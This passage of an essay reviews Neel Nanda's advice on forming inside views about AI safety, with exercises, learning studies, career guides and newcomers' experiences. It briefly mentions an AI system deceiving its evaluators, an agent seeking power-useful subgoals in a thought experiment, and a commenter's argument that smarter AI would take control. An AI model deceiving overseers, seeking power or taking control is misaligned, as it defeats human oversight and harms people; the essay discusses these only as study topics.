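Soares concedes that his list has the same weakness as Carlsmith's. A world competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than multiplying the separate probabilities would suggest. He remains pessimistic because he thinks the world is incompetent across the board. A commenter called titotal pointed out that Soares also leaves out a premise he treats as nearly certain, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Nanda's much cruder tree includes this premise as its third claim.

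It seems sensible to build the tree in both directions and compare each total with a direct guess. A large difference is a reason to look for a missing route or a badly estimated step. Shlegeris is enthusiastic about marking gaps, but he often thinks it better to weigh many separate arguments than to attempt one complete calculation. He lets his larger beliefs shift slowly as individual arguments gain or lose credibility.

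In his reply to Nanda, Rohin Shah agreed that a tree is a decent way to measure how detailed an inside view is, but he was less sure that it is a good way to build one. The hard part is finding the right sub-claims, and a beginner's first two levels will be bad and change. Even he and Shlegeris break down the case for working on AI safety differently. Shah can now write out a tree and expect its upper levels to last for years, so the claims at the bottom are probably worth investigating, but a beginner might spend weeks on a branch they later delete.

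Shah still strongly recommended the exercises. His objection is mainly a reason to change their order. A newcomer who summarises a good argument first can then examine its sub-claims, as Exercise 3 allows, instead of relying on their own five-minute breakdown.

### Understanding before evaluating

The other half of the method is to separate understanding a view from deciding whether it is right. Nanda finds it extremely hard to do both at once. People nod along to an idea that feels obvious without noticing its flaws, or dismiss a weird one before they have seen its merits. He recommends that readers who are trying to understand a view take the author's assumptions as given and see what follows. If a step looks dodgy, the reader can add "this claim is actually valid" to the list of assumptions and carry on.

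Exercise 2 is to take rough notes while reading something, then set a timer and spend at least five minutes turning them into a short, coherent summary. Nanda likes bullet points and suggests looking for assumptions the author doesn't state. A mathematician, for instance, may assume that the main obstacle to AGI is a lack of clever ideas. Readers can say the summary aloud, compare it with a friend's, or post it as a comment on the original.

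In conversation, the equivalent is paraphrasing. After asking researchers how their work reduces the danger, Nanda repeats the answer in his own words and asks what he got wrong or left out. He has found that people correct a mistaken summary more easily than they teach from scratch, and that saying something confused out loud quickly shows him that he is confused. Anyone who can't do this on the spot can write up the conversation and send it to the researcher for comments. Nanda also asks which claims would make the researcher work on something else if they turned out to be false. The conversation is completely different with people who chose their topic because it suits them or they enjoy it.

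A harder technique is steelmanning, which means making the strongest possible case for a claim. Nanda suggests opening a blank document, imagining a world in which the claim is true, and working out what would explain that world. He recommends trying for at least 15 minutes before giving up.

Shlegeris doesn't think every speaker deserves this much time. He distinguishes between learning what someone believes, well enough to predict their answer to a new question, and scrapping their talk for parts, which means keeping whichever pieces seem good on their own. Nobody has time to understand everyone that well, so Nanda's approach makes most sense for the few researchers whose whole way of thinking a newcomer might adopt.

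Evaluation comes after understanding. In Exercise 3, the reader sets another five-minute timer and zooms in on an interesting sub-claim from their own tree or from the model they summarised. In Exercise 4, they spend five minutes generating counter-arguments to a sub-claim. Nanda advises aiming for quantity first, then keeping only the objections that seem legitimate. When an argument provokes instant disagreement, he suggests finding at least one point to agree with before objecting. Sometimes he can agree only that dying from AI would be bad, but he often absorbs something new. If the reader is still confused after this, the claim should stay in the tree as a black box.

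Shah doubted that someone could understand a view well enough to make new predictions from it but be unable to evaluate it. Nanda gave the example of short AI timelines. He might see that the rest of the view follows if scaling laws continue, without knowing why people expect them to. He would then feel that he understood the view fairly well and might defer to it, but he couldn't judge it. Shah answered that the part Nanda can't evaluate is exactly the part he doesn't understand. He called the difference mostly semantic.

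He is right about this example. Both of them are describing a tree of claims in which one claim hasn't been broken down, and the uncertainty about that claim carries through to any decision based on the tree. But Carlsmith's report suggests that someone can understand an argument and still be unsure how to judge it. Carlsmith presumably understands his own argument as well as anyone, yet his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind. When he tried low and high values for every premise, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%. A newcomer who could explain every step of the report would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

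### Doing research or thinking about it

In March, Nanda summed up his preference for learning by doing as "Don't be a monk". He suggests spending ten hours on a piece of research, writing it up, hearing the criticism and seeing what changes. In the long run, he would spend about 10% of working time on strategy and forming views, and more around a big decision such as choosing a career. He also suggests spending an hour alone with a blank document, writing out the case for AI safety as the most important problem and then attacking every part that seems off.

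When Shah said that months of thinking had worked for him, Nanda replied that he would find this exhausting and that his advice might not generalise well. Shah also did some research in those months, but thought it mostly irrelevant to his view of the overall risk. He did learn how to do research from practice and from his advisers. Nanda credits time in the field with showing him a range of agendas and their flaws. Shah got much the same from reading papers and blog posts. Both learned from other people's ideas, and a newcomer without colleagues nearby can at least do so by reading, as Shah did.

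### Experiments on summarising and counter-arguments

Nanda guesses that summarising a text doubles the time it takes and yields ten times the value. Experiments on students support summarising, but not a tenfold benefit. In *Notetaking and Depth of Processing* (Bretzing and Kulhavy, 1979), high-school students read a 2,000-word text about an imaginary tribe. Those who wrote a three-line summary of each page did better on later questions than those who copied out lines or only read, but no better than those who took notes in their own words. *Improving Students' Learning With Effective Learning Techniques* (Dunlosky and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten study techniques and rated summarising as low in usefulness, largely because many students do it badly without training.

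Recalling a text from memory has stronger support. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students study short passages, then spend the same length of time either rereading them or writing down what they could remember. After five minutes, the students who reread recalled 81%, against 75% for those who had practised recall. After a week, they recalled 42%, against 56%. This suggests putting the notes away before writing the summary, which Nanda's exercise doesn't require. But the result is for memory of simple facts, and none of these studies tested whether students could find the weak step in an argument, which is what a newcomer to AI safety most needs from a summary.

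The closest evidence on counter-arguments comes from *Considering the Opposite* (1984), in which Lord, Lepper and Preston showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty one study that found it deterred murder and one that found it didn't. People told to be fair and unbiased still rated the study they agreed with as better. That bias disappeared among people told to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. A newcomer can ask this question about any paper on AI risk. However, it is more specific than Nanda's exercise, and the participants were given two studies, whereas someone judging whether AGI would seek power has to come up with most of the considerations alone.

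Nanda's preference for quantity may even backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways a past event could have turned out differently. Those who had to find ten ended up more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely, apparently because they took the difficulty of the task as a sign that there were few alternatives. A newcomer who runs out of objections after three may likewise decide a claim is solid when they just don't know the subject yet. Reading a good critic before starting the timer would make that mistake less likely.

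## Use in training newcomers, and what newcomers report

### Courses and career guides

Three guides for newcomers recommend Nanda's March post, and none mentions the August post with the exercises. In 2022 the organisers of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course that Nanda had taken, included the March post in a list of eleven optional readings about careers. They described it as advice on building models that direct research towards real problems. Participants chose the two or three readings that seemed most relevant, then spent five to ten minutes working out what they meant for their plans.

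Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) draws much more heavily on the March post. He published the guide in June, two months before the August post. Nanda helped him start it, and Rogers-Smith admits to copying from him. His definition of forming one's own views follows Nanda's closely and uses the same three written arguments as examples. He recommends the March post three times, once for readers who find the idea scary or paralysing.

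But he kept only three of Nanda's four reasons: better research, motivation and the benefit to the field's knowledge. He left out truer beliefs. He also said that people should invest more in their own views the more control they have over the direction of their work, so someone who leads research needs them much more than someone who carries out other people's projects. A person still learning to program can wait, but should think carefully about alignment before choosing a PhD topic. This is close to the position Nanda and Shah reached in August, after Shah objected.

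Rogers-Smith's exercises are also longer than Nanda's. One is Holden Karnofsky's "minimal trust investigation", in which a person checks a claim while trusting others as little as possible. Another, for people considering conceptual research, is to read about one topic for around 50 hours and then spend another 50 trying to say something new about it. Rogers-Smith tells them not to worry if they come up with little, because the point is to find out whether they enjoy the work.

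*AI safety researcher career review* makes Rogers-Smith's guide its top recommendation for readers who already know the field well, and 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* thanks him for his help. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, released an audio version of the guide with minor updates by Adam Jones. The guide is long and mostly about machine learning, PhDs and jobs, so these endorsements are poor evidence that many people followed its links to Nanda. *AGI safety career advice* recommends Nanda's technical guide to interpretability, not *Concrete Advice*, and advises most people who have already chosen alignment research to put practical research skills first and pick up many of the concepts along the way.

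*How and why should I form my own views about AI safety?*, an answer on the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, is more insistent. It calls forming an inside view "the standard advice" for researchers, policymakers, grantmakers and anyone else making strategic decisions about AI risk. It argues mainly from truth, saying that people without a model of how AI could go wrong will have largely unfounded opinions and may put great effort into work that is useless or even harmful. The answer then suggests the March post as possibly helpful, although in that post Nanda was unconvinced by the argument from truth and said the standard advice had nearly driven him out of the field.

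The clearest evidence that anyone has taught the method in Nanda's August post is *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, a set of workshop slides probably from Nanda himself.

### What organisers should pass on

In March, Nanda advised people who run groups and courses to focus more on teaching the habit of building models than on passing on their own conclusions. He said they should explain their models in full but present them as models, and also describe what other people believe. To avoid starting information cascades, he tries to tell listeners which of his beliefs he is confident in, which are controversial, which he has thought hard about, and which he has taken from someone else.

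Nanda thinks people who mostly do community building can manage without inside views on hard technical questions, since their job is to help others form views. A LessWrong administrator who read the March post was less comfortable with this. They had a solid view that AGI was important and might come fairly soon, but no solid view of what people should do about it. They still had to decide which posts to promote to the Alignment Forum and which projects to foster. Both the administrator and Nanda favoured funding every promising approach, but space at the administrator's offices and retreats was limited, so they also had to choose whom to include. By Rogers-Smith's test, the administrator needs more of a view than someone who leads a weekly discussion group, because the administrator influences the direction of other people's work.

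A course organiser who later co-founded BlueDot Impact thought it better instead to support several agendas and become an expert on how courses work and how people respond to them. The organiser reasoned that researchers disagree so much about which work is valuable that most of their views are probably wrong, and that an organiser's own view would probably be wrong too. The organiser still wanted to understand each agenda well enough to predict how its supporters would answer a question they hadn't yet considered.

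That is close to Shah's minimum for people outside research. His check is to describe an experiment in which an agent pursues a subgoal useful for almost any goal, which is harder than it sounds. Someone might propose training a battery-powered agent to fetch various objects in a simulated building, and seeing whether it goes to the charger first whatever it has to fetch. But if the training rewards charging, the agent may only have learned a habit. The designer has to reward only the fetching, then test the agent in new buildings and see whether it skips the charger when the battery is already full. Someone who has only memorised that AI systems will seek power probably can't work this out, because it requires understanding why the subgoal follows from the goal.

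According to Rogers-Smith, DeepMind was happy to talk to potential research contributors as long as they could explain what such subgoals are. Shah's check would work better as an exercise than as an entry requirement.

### Newcomers who tried and struggled

In the August post, Nanda lists unhealthy attitudes to inside views that he has noticed, especially in himself. Most of them match his story as a student. He adds that when everyone around them seems confident, people conclude that everyone must have a great inside view, that forming one must be easy, and that they themselves just aren't trying.

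Shah often encourages people to build inside views, so he asked what fraction of those who try have these problems. Nanda guessed maybe 40%, based on his own experience and on people who had told him that they found the process stressful or his posts useful. He pointed out the selection bias, since people who had no trouble had little reason to write to him, so the figure mainly suggests that the problem isn't rare. He also thought that the task is hard, and more overwhelming when someone's status, identity and career plans depend on it.

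One student who read the March post ran a community group and had started telling its members how important inside views were. But the student found forming one practically and emotionally difficult, felt like an impostor, and thought it was low-status not to have one, though they blamed some of this on their own anxiety. They were three months from graduating and had been trying to decide by then whether to move into AI safety research. Nanda's story reassured them that they could take longer.

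A data scientist who volunteered for the effective altruism group in Finland wrote a much longer account in 2022. Although she had a master's degree in computer science and about five years' experience of machine learning, she avoided the question of AI risk for years. First she told people that she hadn't read enough to have an opinion. Then she decided that she wasn't talented enough to work on AI risk, and later that other threats, such as a pandemic from a laboratory leak, were more likely. She became suspicious of this last excuse when she noticed that she only found catastrophes plausible in fields she knew nothing about.

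Meanwhile, other people were deferring to her. One told her that they now took AI risk less seriously because she worked in AI and didn't seem to think it was important. She was only hesitant, but people were starting to treat her hesitation as expert evidence, which is how an information cascade begins. She decided she owed people a proper opinion and started to read.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made her take the danger less seriously, partly because one of its proposals involved the values of AI systems built by aliens elsewhere in the multiverse. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* seemed much more credible to her, but she still could not connect it with current technology. She then took AGI Safety Fundamentals, where she looked for participants who had known machine learning before they became interested in safety. All three who told her what had convinced them named *Superintelligence*.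 When she asked her friends what they had read before they were convinced, they usually said they had always thought AI risk was important.

During the course she realised that she was playing a character who used the right jargon, compared machines to animals with ease and talked about AI safety as something "we" should work on. After each meeting she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. Playing the character let her join the discussion, but new arguments changed the character's views and not her own intuitions. She was also afraid of concluding that AI risk was not a priority, because that would mean the movement she had joined to do good had made an enormous mistake, and she might have to leave it. She eventually asked her friends whether they would mind if she never formed an opinion. They said they wouldn't, and she concluded that the expectation had come mostly from herself.

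Nanda's exercises would have helped with only part of this. A timer and a blank document are useful to someone who can write down what they actually believe, and she was no longer sure she could. His advice on conversation fits her better. Her friends kept sending links, which rarely addressed what confused her. She wanted one person to set aside the expert opinions, explain their own beliefs and listen to her messy ones.

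She had once half accepted the objection that an AI system clever enough to know what people meant would do it, and through her effort she learned to explain why it might not. She also complained that the course materials described an AI system as deceiving its evaluators when, in her view, people had simply labelled images badly. The curriculum's designer replied that the wording was ambiguous and rewrote it to distinguish deliberate deception from behaviour that merely misleads people.

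Another reader thought Nanda undervalued the benefit to the community, and argued that the case for AI safety had improved a great deal in two years because more people had published their own views. Nanda answered tentatively that the benefit might be small when divided among everyone who tried, and that the people readiest to give up are the least likely to contribute much. The data scientist's small correction is evidence against that last claim. She was the kind of person who might have given up, and she noticed a problem that more enthusiastic participants had evidently let pass.

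### Fellows who never stop to think

A more recent post describes almost the opposite problem. Its author, a researcher, spoke one-to-one with roughly 75 people on the ERA, IAPS, GovAI, LASR and Pivotal fellowships, short programmes that train people for careers in AI safety and governance. The author thinks a large fraction of fellows could not explain in detail even one way AI might cause an existential catastrophe, predict what a leading alignment researcher would say about a new question, or write out their own account of the danger and mark where they are deferring to others. The author includes themselves in this description.

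The post gives four causes. Fellowships last eight to twelve weeks, which is barely enough time to start a project. Mentors usually have their own agendas, and a good mentee works on a well-defined piece of one instead of spending three weeks questioning it. Employers can easily judge a paper, but not a better understanding of why alignment is hard. Finally, people on a selective fellowship about existential risk are embarrassed to admit they don't know why AI poses one, so the most confused are the least likely to mention it.

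These are impressions from career chats, feedback sessions and casual conversations. The author did not test anyone or count how many fellows failed each check. Most of the 75 were in governance, and the author is less sure that the argument applies to technical researchers. They concede that research itself, with good mentors, experiments and dead ends, may be the best way to build understanding. They want fellowships to balance output and understanding better, but would rather have one that pushes for output than one that produces thirty deeply confused people and no papers.

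A mentor's agenda need not keep fellows from forming inside views if they learn the reasons for it and not only their own part of it. Rogers-Smith recommended the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, now called MATS, as a structured way to absorb a mentor's worldview, much as Nanda absorbed Chris Olah's.

Nanda worried that people felt too much pressure to think independently, while this author worries that they do too little of it. Both can be right, because Nanda's 40% is a guess about people who are trying to form inside views, and many of these fellows have never seriously tried. The two problems may also make each other worse. If confused fellows keep quiet, their peers will think they are confident. Some will then assume that somebody else has checked the argument and get on with their projects. Others will decide, as Nanda did, that they alone are failing.

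General advice is risky because readers need different things. Nanda tells readers that something is wrong if they don't feel deeply confused, which could alarm an anxious student who already thinks about little else. He also gives very stressed people full permission to forget about inside views, which a busy fellow might take as an excuse never to start. A forum post can't be tailored to each reader, but an organiser who knows both of these people can give each the advice they need.

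The post recommends three strategies. The first is to write an argument for AI risk without looking anything up, and investigate wherever one gets stuck. The second is to spend perhaps five hours a week on one senior researcher's work until one can predict and explain that person's views. The third is to set a goal of being able to explain one route to catastrophe to a smart outsider by the end of the fellowship. Nanda recommends strategies similar to the first two. The third adds a deadline, which would probably help a fellow who keeps putting the question off but could be bad for someone like Nanda, who suffered from setting himself one.

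One reader of the post argued in a few lines that anything that is smarter than people, pursues goals, learns from experience and can be copied cheaply will end up in control, and that the best humans can hope for is to be kept as pets. The reader saw nothing especially confusing about this. Others objected that an aligned system would still do what humans wanted, and the discussion moved on to whether alignment could last. So a short argument can pass the test of being explained to an outsider and still contain a large black box, but writing this one down let other people find it within a few replies.

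No published study has measured whether Nanda's exercises, or these strategies, lead to more accurate views or better research. Fellowship directors could test the exercises by randomly assigning half of a cohort to spend a few hours on them while the others continue with their projects. At the end, all the fellows could try to predict a researcher's answers to questions they hadn't seen, and judges who didn't know each fellow's group could assess their projects.
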